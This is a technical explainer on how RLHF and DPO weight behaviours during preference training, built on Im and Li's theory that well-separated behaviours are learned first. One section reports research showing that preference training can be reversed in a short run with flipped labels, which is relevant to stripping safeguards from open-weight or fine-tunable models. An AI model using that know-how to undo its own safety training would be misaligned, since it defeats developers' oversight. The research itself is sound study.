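# How RLHF and DPO prioritise behaviours during training

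## Preference data, reward models and the two training objectives

Preference training is a late stage in building a chat model. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. They then usually train it on examples of the responses they want, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After that, they collect comparisons in which people, or a strong model standing in for them, mark the better of two responses to the same prompt. Preference training uses these comparisons to make the model more likely to produce the kind of response that annotators mark as better.

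Most of this training uses one of two methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second network learns to score responses, and the language model then learns to produce responses that score well. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build its InstructGPT models. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the other method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring network. Both are still in use. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, open models from late 2025, among those whose developers used DPO or a mixture containing it. Lambert thinks that DPO leads to a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineers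 to do something stronger.

RLHF and DPO both teach some of the behaviours in the preference comparisons faster and more fully than others. This matters most when the behaviour learned slowly is something like honesty or refusing a dangerous request. The two training objectives explain why this happens, and a single example can illustrate both.

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For example, a prompt might ask how to get onto a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One response declines and suggests asking the neighbour, while the other gives working instructions. An annotator marks the refusal as chosen and the instructions as rejected, but the label doesn't record why. The refusal is probably also shorter and more formal than the instructions, so the pair alone doesn't show whether the annotator preferred it for refusing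 or for its length or tone.

### From text to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, write the last stage of this calculation as follows. The body of the network turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, the hidden embedding. The output layer holds a list of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's logit, a raw score. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

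Suppose the refusal would start with "I" and the instructions with "First", that these tokens have logits of 1.0 and 2.4, and that no other token is possible. Softmax then gives them probabilities of about 20% and 80%. These probabilities depend only on the gap of 1.4 between the logits. Since *e* to the power 1.4 is about 4, "First" is about four times as likely as "I". Equivalently, the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits.

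The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. For a response of a hundred tokens, a value like −60 is ordinary. If the model gives the refusal a log-probability of −60.0 and the instructions −58.6, the odds stay at 1 to 4. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a policy (written π). The reference policy (π_ref) is the frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

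Training uses a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly on the data. For each adjustable number in the network, the gradient of the loss gives how much the loss would change if that number rose slightly. A gradient step changes all these numbers a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the change. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset.

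### The reward model

RLHF begins by turning comparisons into scores. The bridge is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response *y* to a prompt *x* a reward *r(x, y)* and makes the chance that *y_w* beats *y_l* depend only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

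The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reward gap between two responses is the log of the odds that annotators pick the higher-scoring one. A gap of 0 means that annotators split evenly, a gap of 1 means that 73% pick the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2 means that 88% do.

To get a reward model, Ouyang and colleagues took the SFT model, removed its output layer and trained it to give one number for a prompt and response. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the annotators' actual choices:

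$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here *y_w* is the chosen response, *y_l* is the rejected one, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. If the reward model scores the chosen Wi-Fi refusal 2 points above the rejected instructions, the pair contributes a loss of 0.13, but if it scores the refusal 2 points below them, the loss is 2.13.

Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change this loss, because the loss depends only on the differences between rewards. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

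The scores are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. The models can also overfit quickly. The labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, and when the team shuffled all the pairs together, the models overfit in a single pass over the data. Keeping each prompt's pairs together in one batch element prevented this. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on combining human feedback with checkable rewards, trains its Bradley-Terry reward models for one epoch because they are known to overfit beyond that.

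### The RLHF objective and its optimum

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that earns the highest average reward while staying close to the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference policy. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses that the policy produces, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets how strongly drift is penalised. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the policy produces responses that the reward model scores highly but people do not like.

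In practice, an algorithm optimises this objective in small steps. The classic choice is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO samples actions from the current policy (tokens, for a language model) and raises the probability of those with a positive advantage, meaning that they turned out better than a learned value function predicted. It also clips the ratio of new to old probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2, which removes the incentive to move further on the same batch. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (Shao and colleagues, 2024), drops the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, making responses that score above it more likely and those below it less likely. GRPO usually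 includes the KL penalty directly in the loss, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

The objective also has an exact solution, which one can find without running any algorithm. With the KL term written out, the quantity to maximise is the policy's average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of log(π/q), where *q* is the reference probability times a factor that grows with the reward:

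$$q(y)=e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This *q* is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum, Z(x), repairs that and shifts the objective only by log Z(x), a constant that does not depend on π. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the repaired *q*. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best policy is

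$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The optimal policy π* reweights the reference policy so that the odds between any two responses are the reference odds times exp(reward gap/β). In the Wi-Fi example, the reference odds of refusing are 1 to 4 and the reward gap is 2 in favour of refusing. If those were the only two possible responses, π* would refuse 40% of the time at β = 2, 65% at β = 1 and 93% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the odds of refusing are multiplied by about 490 million, so π* almost never gives the instructions. A response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward, which is one reason the SFT stage matters so much.

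Settings used in practice are even more extreme. Ouyang and colleagues got their best results with β between 0.01 and 0.02. At 0.02, a one-point difference in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by *e* to the power 50. Spread over a response of a hundred tokens, that is a factor of about 1.65 per token, which is still a large change to the policy.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

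Rafailov and colleagues read the formula for the optimum backwards. If the best policy follows from the reward, then the reward follows from the best policy. Taking logs and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log Z(x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)\big]$$

Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the reward gap, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy π in place of π* leaves a loss that needs nothing except log-probabilities:

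$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m)\big],\qquad m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]$$

The margin *m* is β times how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. It plays the same role in the DPO loss as the reward gap does in the reward-model loss, and the margin and reward gap are equal at the optimum that DPO and RLHF share. How far this equivalence holds in real training runs is a separate question. Im and Li, who rely on it, expect similar effects in reinforcement learning but ask for further study before anyone draws firm conclusions. As the formulas show, the methods also differ in practice because DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, while RLHF keeps sampling new responses from the policy as it changes.

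Suppose some DPO updates raise the refusal's log-probability from −60.0 to −55.0 and lower that of the instructions from −58.6 to −60.6. The changes are +5 and −2, a difference of 7, so at β = 0.1 the margin is 0.7.

The gradient shows what each pair contributes to an update. The slope of −log σ(m) with respect to *m* is −σ(−m), and the reference policy is frozen, so its terms drop out:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

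The bracketed term gives the direction of the update, towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight, which Lambert describes as "how wrong" the model is about the pair.

Before the first step, the policy and the reference policy are the same model, so every margin is zero. Every pair therefore has a weight of exactly ½, regardless of how much the behaviour matters, how likely the model already was to get it right, or how much the annotators agreed. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, counts this equal treatment among DPO's weaknesses, since preference data can record how strong a preference is. Several variants of DPO try to restore that information. Pairs with equal weight can still have different effects, because the bracketed gradients differ in size and direction from pair to pair, and gradients that point the same way add up.

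From then on the weights spread out. A pair has a weight of 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.12 at a margin of 2, and 0.02 at a margin of 4, so pairs that the model has fitted contribute little to the update. A pair moving in the wrong direction gains weight, but never to more than 1, which is twice its starting weight.

The margin measures how much the relative likelihood of the two responses has changed since the start of training, not which response is now more likely, so "wrong" has a narrow sense here. In the Wi-Fi example, the refusal was once four times less likely than the instructions and is now about 270 times more likely, yet the pair still has a weight of 0.33 and training keeps increasing the refusal's relative likelihood. If a pair's rejected response instead starts out ahead by 40 in log-probability, the margin is already 4 when the two responses become equally likely. The weight has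 by then fallen to 0.02, so the pair has little further effect on training even though the model does not yet favour the chosen response.

### Which way β runs

Here β always means the strength of the pull towards the reference policy, so a larger β means less drift. Its inverse, 1/β, is the optimisation pressure. Some papers use β for that inverse, so applying their formulas here unchanged would reverse the conclusions about β.

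The role of β also differs between methods in subtler ways. In the method of Schulman and colleagues, β weights a penalty on distance from the policy just before the current update, so it limits the size of each step but not the total drift. Among the DPO variants that Lambert describes, identity preference optimisation (IPO) pulls the bracketed log-ratio difference towards a fixed target of 1/(2β), while SimPO has no reference policy, so its β cannot measure closeness to one. Typical values also vary widely. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), a paper on training with checkable rewards and human demonstrations, the GRPO runs use no KL penalty for two tasks and a very small one for story writing, where training Llama models was unstable without it.

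| Work | What β controls | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Drift from the SFT model, in PPO | 0.01–0.02 worked best |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Drift from the reference policy, in DPO | 0.1 by default, 0.5 for summarisation |
| Im and Li | The same, in DPO | 0.01 |
| *RLBFF* | KL penalty in reinforcement learning | 0.01 worked best |
| *Right in the Right Way* | KL penalty in GRPO | 0, or 0.001 for stories |
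| Schulman and colleagues | Distance from the previous policy, in PPO on robotics tasks | 0.3 to 10 tried |

The same β can exert different pressure in different RLHF runs, because reward models score on different scales and doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. In DPO, β also determines how quickly a pair's weight falls as the model fits it. A log-ratio difference of 20 reduces the weight to 0.12 at β = 0.1, but only to 0.45 at β = 0.01. In a short run at β = 0.01, most pairs therefore stay close to their initial weight.

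### Three meanings of "prioritise"

Researchers mean different things when they say that training prioritises a behaviour. They may mean, as Im and Li do, that the model learns it sooner, so that its loss falls in fewer steps than the loss for other behaviours in the same data. They may mean that the behaviour has changed more than others by the end of training, whenever the change happened. Or they may mean that the model favours it when it conflicts with another behaviour.

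The behaviour a model learns first, the one that changes most and the one that wins in a conflict can all be different. A model might pick up a preference for bulleted lists almost at once and then stop, having had little to learn, while its refusals shift slowly but change much more overall. Which behaviour wins in a conflict can depend on the instructions given to annotators, rather than on learning dynamics. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, Ouyang and colleagues had their labellers put helpfulness first in the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Under the training rule, a labeller might well have marked the Wi-Fi instructions as the chosen response.

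The formula for the optimum, π*, helps predict how much a behaviour changes and, through the rewards, which behaviour wins a conflict, but not which one the model learns sooner. π* depends only on the reference policy, the reward and β, not on the number of steps, the learning rate or the size of each pair's gradient. If two preferences have the same reward gap, the optimum multiplies the odds by the same factor for both, but the model may learn one much sooner than the other. Suppose both close the remaining distance to the optimum at a constant proportional rate, one five times as fast as the other. When the faster has covered 90% of the distance, the slower has covered 37%.

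With unlimited training the difference would disappear, but developers stop early, so the model learns less of whatever it is slow to learn. Im and Li train for one epoch and say that one or two is standard in fine-tuning, to avoid overfitting. The reinforcement learning runs in *Right in the Right Way* also last one epoch.

Another reason DPO's results depend on when training stops is that most datasets hold only one label per pair. If 88% of annotators preferred the refusal and the data included all their votes, the updates in the two directions would balance at a margin of 2. With no opposing votes, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises the loss for a pair considered by itself. The pair's final margin therefore depends on how fast the margin was changing and when the developers stopped training.

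## Why DPO learns clearly separated preferences first

At the first step of DPO every pair has a weight of ½, so if the model learns one behaviour faster than another, the difference must come from the gradients that the weights multiply. Im and Li studied these gradients in a case simple enough to solve, where each response is a single word. They found that DPO learns a behaviour faster when the model's embeddings already keep the behaviour's positive and negative examples far apart.

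### A task with one-word answers

Im and Li used the Persona dataset, which Anthropic released in 2022. It covers personality traits, political and religious views, and goals that an AI might have. Each persona comes with 500 statements that fit it (positive) and 500 that go against it (negative). For agreeableness, a statement about treating people kindly is positive, while one about enjoying arguments is negative. The model is prompted to say whether it would make a given statement. For a positive statement, "Yes" is the chosen response and "No" is the rejected one. For a negative statement, the reverse is true.

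The theory covers the case where the body of the network is frozen and only the output layer is trained. The hidden embedding of each statement, *g(x)*, therefore stays fixed, and training changes only the lists of numbers that the output layer holds for "Yes" and "No". This makes the model a linear classifier. Subtracting the "No" list from the "Yes" list gives a direction in embedding space, and "Yes" is the more likely answer for embeddings that point that way.

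The preference distinguishability of a behaviour is the distance between the average embedding of its positive statements, μ₊, and the average embedding of its negative statements, μ₋. In Llama-2-7B, this distance was larger for agreeableness than for belief in total utilitarianism, whose positive and negative embeddings overlapped more.

### How separation sets the speed

Since the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, the margin in this task depends on the weights in a simple way. If *u* is the "Yes" list minus the "No" list, the margin of a positive statement after *t* steps is

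$$m=\beta\,(u_t-u_0)\cdot g(x)$$

and a negative statement has the same expression with a minus sign. To raise the margins, a gradient step adds the embeddings of positive statements to the "Yes" list and subtracts those of negative statements. It makes the opposite change to the "No" list. With a learning rate of η, the first step changes the "Yes" list by

$$\Delta W[\text{Yes}]=\frac{\eta\beta}{4}\,b,\qquad b=\hat\mu_+-\hat\mu_-$$

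where the hats mark averages over the training statements. The factor of ¼ is the starting weight of ½ times another ½, because positive and negative statements each make up half the data.

Anything all the embeddings share cancels out of *b*. Suppose embeddings had only two entries, with averages of (3, 1) for positive statements and (−1, 1) for negative ones. Then *b* is (4, 0). The second entry, which might reflect the wording of the question, has no effect on the update.

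Substituting this update into the margin formula shows that the behaviour's average margin rises by β²η‖b‖²/4, where ‖b‖ is the length of *b*. Doubling the separation quadruples the margin gained from the first step, because it doubles both the size of the update and the margin's sensitivity to an update of a given size.

### The three theorems

The theorems of Im and Li extend this reasoning beyond the first step. They treat the embeddings as random draws from two distributions, one for each kind of statement, with limits on their size and spread. The distributions can be normal or have somewhat heavier tails. The number of entries in an embedding is *d*, and the separation is written as a power of it, *d* to the power Δ. Theorem 4.1 states that, with high probability, the output layer's weights after *t* steps satisfy

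$$\|W_U(t)-W_U(0)\|\le 6\,\beta'\eta\,t\,d^{\,\Delta-\frac12},\qquad \beta=\frac{\beta'}{\sqrt d}$$

If *s* stands for the separation, the right-hand side is 6βηts, so the limit on how far the weights can move grows in proportion to both the number of steps and the separation.

This is only an upper bound, so it permits faster learning for well-separated behaviours but doesn't guarantee it. It is also loose. If the training averages match the true ones, the actual change at the first step is about 0.35βηs, a seventeenth of what the bound allows.

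The proof of the second theorem shows that the "Yes" list moves by at least βηts/16 when the embeddings cluster tightly enough around their averages. This lower bound and the upper bound are both proportional to separation, but they differ by a factor of 96. The bounds alone therefore establish which of two behaviours moves the weights further only if one has more than 96 times the separation of the other. For smaller differences, the evidence has to come from the first-step calculation and the experiments.

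Theorem 4.2 concerns direction instead of distance. A nearly ideal classifier would separate the two kinds of statement along the line from μ₋ to μ₊. Let φ be the cosine similarity between the model's initial direction and this line (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). After *t* steps the similarity is at least

$$\varphi+\frac{(1-13d^{-v}-\varphi)\,\beta\eta\,t\,s}{8\|W_B\|+\frac{1}{24\beta' c_n'}}$$

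Here ‖W_B‖ is the length of the initial "Yes" minus "No" direction, *v* is larger when the embeddings cluster more tightly, and *c′ₙ* is a constant that limits their size. The guaranteed improvement per step is proportional to the separation *s*. The guarantee holds for a number of steps inversely proportional to *s*, so a well-separated behaviour reaches the same total guaranteed improvement in fewer steps. But that total is tiny, since the formula gives a rise in cosine similarity of less than 0.01 at the last step the guarantee covers.

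Theorem 4.3 extends the result from direction to accuracy. If at least *p*% of the statements lie on the correct side of the ideal boundary and far enough from it, the model classifies at least *p*% correctly after a number of steps that is again inversely proportional to the separation. However, the formula for "far enough" always requires a distance greater than the length of the longest embedding that the proof allows, so no statement can satisfy it. An earlier line of the proof gives a usable condition, that the distance must be at least √(1 − S²)/S times the length of the statement's embedding, where *S* is the cosine similarity that training has reached. At *S* = 0.9, for example, that is 48% of the length. The qualitative conclusion that clearer separation speeds up learning still holds, but the theorem cannot predict the accuracy of a real model.

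### Several behaviours in one update

Real preference data mixes many behaviours, and one gradient step has to serve them all. Suppose there are *K* behaviours with equal amounts of data, and behaviour *i* has mean-difference vector *b_i*. All weights are ½ at the start, so the first update is the sum of what the behaviours would contribute separately, each scaled down by *K*. It is therefore proportional to the average

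$$\bar b=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}b_i$$

If one behaviour supplied more of the data, it would count for more in this average.

To see how much the shared update helps behaviour *i*, one can repeat the earlier calculation with the average vector in place of the behaviour's own. Its average margin changes by β²η/4 times the dot product of *b̄* and *b_i*. Im and Li rescale this product to get the behaviour's priority level:

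$$P_i=\frac{\bar b\cdot b_i}{\|\bar b\|\,\|b_*\|}$$

where *b\** is the longest of the vectors. The denominator is the same for every behaviour, so it affects the scale but not the ranking. A priority level can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and a negative one means that the first step makes the behaviour worse.

If one behaviour has *b₁* = (4, 0) and a second has *b₂* = (0, 1), their average is (2, 0.5), and its dot products with the two vectors are 8 and 0.5. The priority levels are about 0.97 and 0.06, so the first behaviour gains sixteen times as much margin as the second, although its separation is four times as large.

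The angle between the vectors also matters. If *b₂* is (−1, 1), the second behaviour is better separated than before, but its vector points partly against *b₁*. The average is now (1.5, 0.5), and its dot product with *b₂* is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. The second behaviour's priority level is about −0.16, and its average margin falls. If *b₂* is instead (1, 1), which has the same length but points partly along *b₁*, the second behaviour gains more than it would if trained alone.

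| *b₁* | *b₂* | Angle between them | Priority of behaviour 1 | Priority of behaviour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | (1, 1) | 45° | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| (4, 0) | (−1, 1) | 135° | 0.95 | −0.16 |

With two behaviours, the first step can harm only the less separated one, whose vector is *b₂*. This happens when *b₁* works against that behaviour more strongly than *b₂* supports it, which means *b₁ · b₂* is below −‖b₂‖². A conflict this strong might arise if a feature of the text counts towards "Yes" for one behaviour and towards "No" for the other. Two equally separated behaviours can slow each other down, but the first step cannot harm either.

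The priority level depends only on how the model represents the examples before preference training and on how much data each behaviour has, not on how important the behaviour is. For a one-word task, a developer could calculate the priority level before training by running the statements through the model once and averaging their embeddings.

### How slower behaviours catch up

The priority level describes only the first step, after which the weights begin to differ. A simplified calculation, which is not from Im and Li, shows how the race continues. Suppose that all the examples of a behaviour share one margin *m*, and that training proceeds smoothly instead of in steps. The margin then grows at a rate of *k*σ(−m), where *k* is proportional to the squared separation. Since σ(−m) is 1/(1 + *e* to the power *m*), solving for the margin gives

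$$m+e^{m}-1=kt$$

Time appears only in the product *kt*. A behaviour with four times the separation has a *k* sixteen times as large, so it reaches any given margin in a sixteenth of the time. The table below compares two such behaviours, each trained separately, with time scaled so that the faster one reaches a margin of 2 at step 100.

| Step | Margin, high separation | Margin, low separation | Ratio of their current speeds |
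|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 4.3 |
| 400 | 3.4 | 0.82 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Learning slows for the faster behaviour because its weight shrinks as the model fits it. By step 400 its weight is 0.03, while the slower behaviour's is still 0.31. In joint training, the well-separated behaviour therefore supplies most of the update at first, but its share falls as more of the update comes from examples the model has not yet learned.

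The same process can later improve a behaviour that the first step harmed. In the example with *b₂* = (−1, 1), under the same simplifying assumptions, the second behaviour's margin falls to about −0.1. It starts to rise once the first behaviour's margin passes 1, because the effect pushing it down has by then weakened by almost half. If training stops before the margin has recovered, the second behaviour ends up worse than it started. A small β makes this more likely in a short run, because pairs keep nearly their full weight for longer.

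### The experiments

Im and Li first tested the theory in the setting it describes, training only the output layer of Llama-2-7B. The five personas they chose, from least to most distinguishable, were belief in average utilitarianism, willingness to build an AI with different goals in order to complete a task, a preference for keeping options open, a desire not to have one's memory erased, and belief in Buddhism. The loss fell much faster for the more distinguishable personas. The weights' distance from their starting values grew roughly linearly over time, and faster when the separation was larger.

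They then trained all the model's parameters for one epoch at β = 0.01. The theorems don't apply here because the embeddings change during training, but loss again fell faster for the more distinguishable personas, both on the training statements and on new ones. The same happened with β at 0.001, 0.1 and 1, although at β = 1 they had to cut the learning rate to a tenth to prevent large oscillations.

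To test the effect of priority level, they trained pairs of personas together. One pair, risk-seeking and pretending to want to help humans while not caring about them, had a large gap in priority, and the higher-priority persona's loss fell clearly faster. Another pair, a desire to influence the world and belief in Islam, had a small gap, and the two losses stayed close together. This held whether they trained only the output layer or the whole model, and full training of Mistral-7B on other pairs gave similar results.

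These 2024 results, mainly loss curves for a handful of personas on two models released in 2023, fit the theory well. But the personas differ in more than their separation, and none of the experiments varied separation while holding everything else constant. For example, a persona might be both better separated and faster to learn because it was more common in the pretraining text. The first-step calculation gives reason to think that separation itself matters when only the output layer changes. For full training, there is good evidence that separation and learning speed are correlated, but not that one causes the other.

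### Training a model to reverse its preferences

After full DPO training, the positive and negative embeddings were generally further apart, and each group was more concentrated. This separation ought to speed up any later training. That includes training towards the opposite preference, because reversing all the labels for a behaviour turns *b* into −*b*, which has the same length but points the other way.

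Im and Li tested this by training models on flipped labels, starting from either the base model or one already trained with DPO on the correct labels. The loss fell considerably faster for the DPO-trained models. This held for personas with low and high separation, and on both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B.

They repeated the test on full-length answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The loss again fell faster when training started from the DPO-trained model. Within 100 steps, the gap between the log-probabilities of the originally preferred and non-preferred responses had returned to near its value in the base model.

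In standard DPO, each run measures its margins from its own starting model. A faster fall in loss therefore shows that the DPO-trained model moves away from its starting point more quickly, not that it ends up with more of the reversed preference than the base model would. The return to the base model's log-probabilities is more direct evidence that someone with the weights and a set of flipped labels could undo much of this preference training in a short run. This is most relevant to models with published weights and to services that let customers fine-tune a model.

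### Learning many values at once

The first-step formula also implies that adding behaviours slows all of them down. If their vectors are at right angles, the average update gives each behaviour only 1/*K* of the margin it would gain if trained alone. Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, followed this effect through training. Their analysis, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, begins with an equation for the margin of a single pair *j*:

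$$\tau\,\frac{dm_j}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-m_i)\;\big[(\mathbf y_{w,j}-\mathbf y_{l,j})\cdot(\mathbf y_{w,i}-\mathbf y_{l,i})\big]\;\big[g(x_i)\cdot g(x_j)\big]$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs, τ is the inverse of the learning rate, and each **y** is a list with a 1 in the position of the response token and 0 everywhere else. The equation sums the influence of every training pair *i* on pair *j*, and each influence is the product of three factors. The first is the weight of pair *i*, as before. The second compares the responses and is 2 if both pairs prefer the same token over the same alternative, −2 if their preferences are opposite, and 0 if they have no tokens in common. The third is the similarity of the prompts' embeddings. When two pairs have similar prompts, they reinforce each other if their preferences are the same and counteract each other if their preferences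 are opposite.

To solve the equation, Im and Li assume that each value has one cluster of positive and one of negative examples, that all values are equally well separated, and that different values vary along directions at right angles. They tested the last assumption on ten randomly chosen personas in Llama-3.1-8B. Embeddings of different personas were very similar at first, but their average similarity was close to zero once the shared component was subtracted. This suggests that the right-angle row of the table above is more typical than strong cooperation or conflict, at least for these personas.

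Under these assumptions, every training pair's margin grows at a rate between β²/(8Kτ) and 5β²/(Kτ) during the early part of training. Doubling the number of values halves both limits. The theory also gives an upper bound on the share of new examples that the model gets wrong, with *Q* training examples in each cluster:

$$\text{error}\le 2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

This bound falls to 5% at about 880 examples per cluster for ten values and about 995 for a hundred. The number of examples needed per value grows only with the logarithm of the number of values, so the total data needed grows slightly faster than the number of values.

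Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas at once. The margins grew more slowly when there were more personas, on both training and new statements. The relationship between the number of personas and the test error was close to linear for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3-8B (R² = 0.97, 0.95 and 0.99). The results for these newer models support the trend but don't test the theorem's bound. The theorem requires at least one example per cluster for every five entries in the embedding, or about 820 for Llama-3.1-8B, and the Persona dataset has only 500. With 500 examples and ten values, the bound is about 75, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1.

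The theory is more informative about pairs where the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. At the end of the period that the theorem covers, no training pair's margin exceeds log 3, or about 1.1. At β = 0.1, the relative likelihood of the two responses has therefore changed by a factor of at most 3 to the power 10, about 59,000. If the rejected response started out more likely than the chosen one by more than this factor, it is still more likely at the end of the period, even though the pair's margin is positive.

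### From one word to full answers

All these results rely on the responses being one word long. "Yes" and "No" are alternatives for the same position, so subtracting their log-probabilities cancels the softmax denominator. In longer responses, this holds only up to and including the first token at which the chosen and rejected responses differ. After that, the model is continuing two different texts, so the embeddings differ and the denominators no longer cancel.

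In Im and Li's replacement for the simple equation, each token of each training response influences the token under study. The size of that influence still depends on the similarity of their embeddings. It also depends on whether the tokens match, how probable each token is in the other's context, and how much the model's predictions overlap in the two contexts. The structure resembles the one-word case, but Im and Li could not derive a comparable guarantee from it. The extra terms also allow effects that the margin does not show, such as likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response itself becomes less probable.

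There is better evidence that models learn full-length pairs in a characteristic order. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded the training step after which each pair's margin stayed above 0.4, using 300 held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat responses with GPT-4 ratings. The pairs crossed this threshold in a very consistent order across 40 runs, which covered four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten subsets of the training data for each. Because the pairs were not in the training data, the order cannot simply reflect which examples the models saw first.

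That consistency would be expected if the order depended on how models represent the pairs, since different models seem to represent them in similar ways. But Gao and colleagues ranked pairs by learning speed and loss, not by the distance between embeddings, so their results don't show that separation is the cause. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) comes a little closer to testing this by sorting pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores. In training runs on 5,000 pairs each, large-gap pairs led to faster convergence and larger margins than small-gap pairs. However, a score gap measures a difference in judged quality, which doesn't necessarily correspond to the distance between the responses inside the model.

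Even if models learn pairs in a consistent order, developers may gain little by presenting the data in that order. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sorts data by the prompt's difficulty and by how distinguishable the responses are. Prioritising prompt difficulty scored 8.35 on one measure, against 8.32 for distinguishability, and the gaps on the other three were 0.4 points or less. Gao and colleagues found that leaving out the hard pairs helped, but that models trained only on easy pairs did about equally well whether the pairs were sorted or shuffled.

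### Easy to learn is not the same as important

Gao and colleagues left the harder half of UltraFeedback's preference pairs out of DPO training. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general chat instructions, this raised the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. These gains could suggest that what DPO learns slowly is not worth learning.

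Many of the hard pairs seem to contain real preferences that small models struggle to learn. If most were mislabelled, reversing their labels should have helped, but when the team did this for the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, performance still dropped as training reached them. Larger models could also use more of the hard data. For Qwen-2.5 models, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion.

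Dropping the hard pairs improved results on a chat benchmark but lowered Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after DPO on the easier half of the data. Mathematical questions were often among the hard pairs removed. Part of the fall occurred because the model often gave the right answer in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The larger Gemma-2-9B showed no such collapse.

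The same could happen with safety behaviours. Whether a model should refuse may depend on a small detail of the request, such as whether a Wi-Fi network belongs to the user or to a neighbour. The two versions of the prompt may have very similar embeddings but opposite preferred responses. The theory predicts that DPO will learn such a distinction slowly, however serious the consequences of a mistake. A difference in tone may be far easier to separate, even though it matters much less. Im and Li similarly conclude that DPO does not necessarily prioritise the behaviours that people would.

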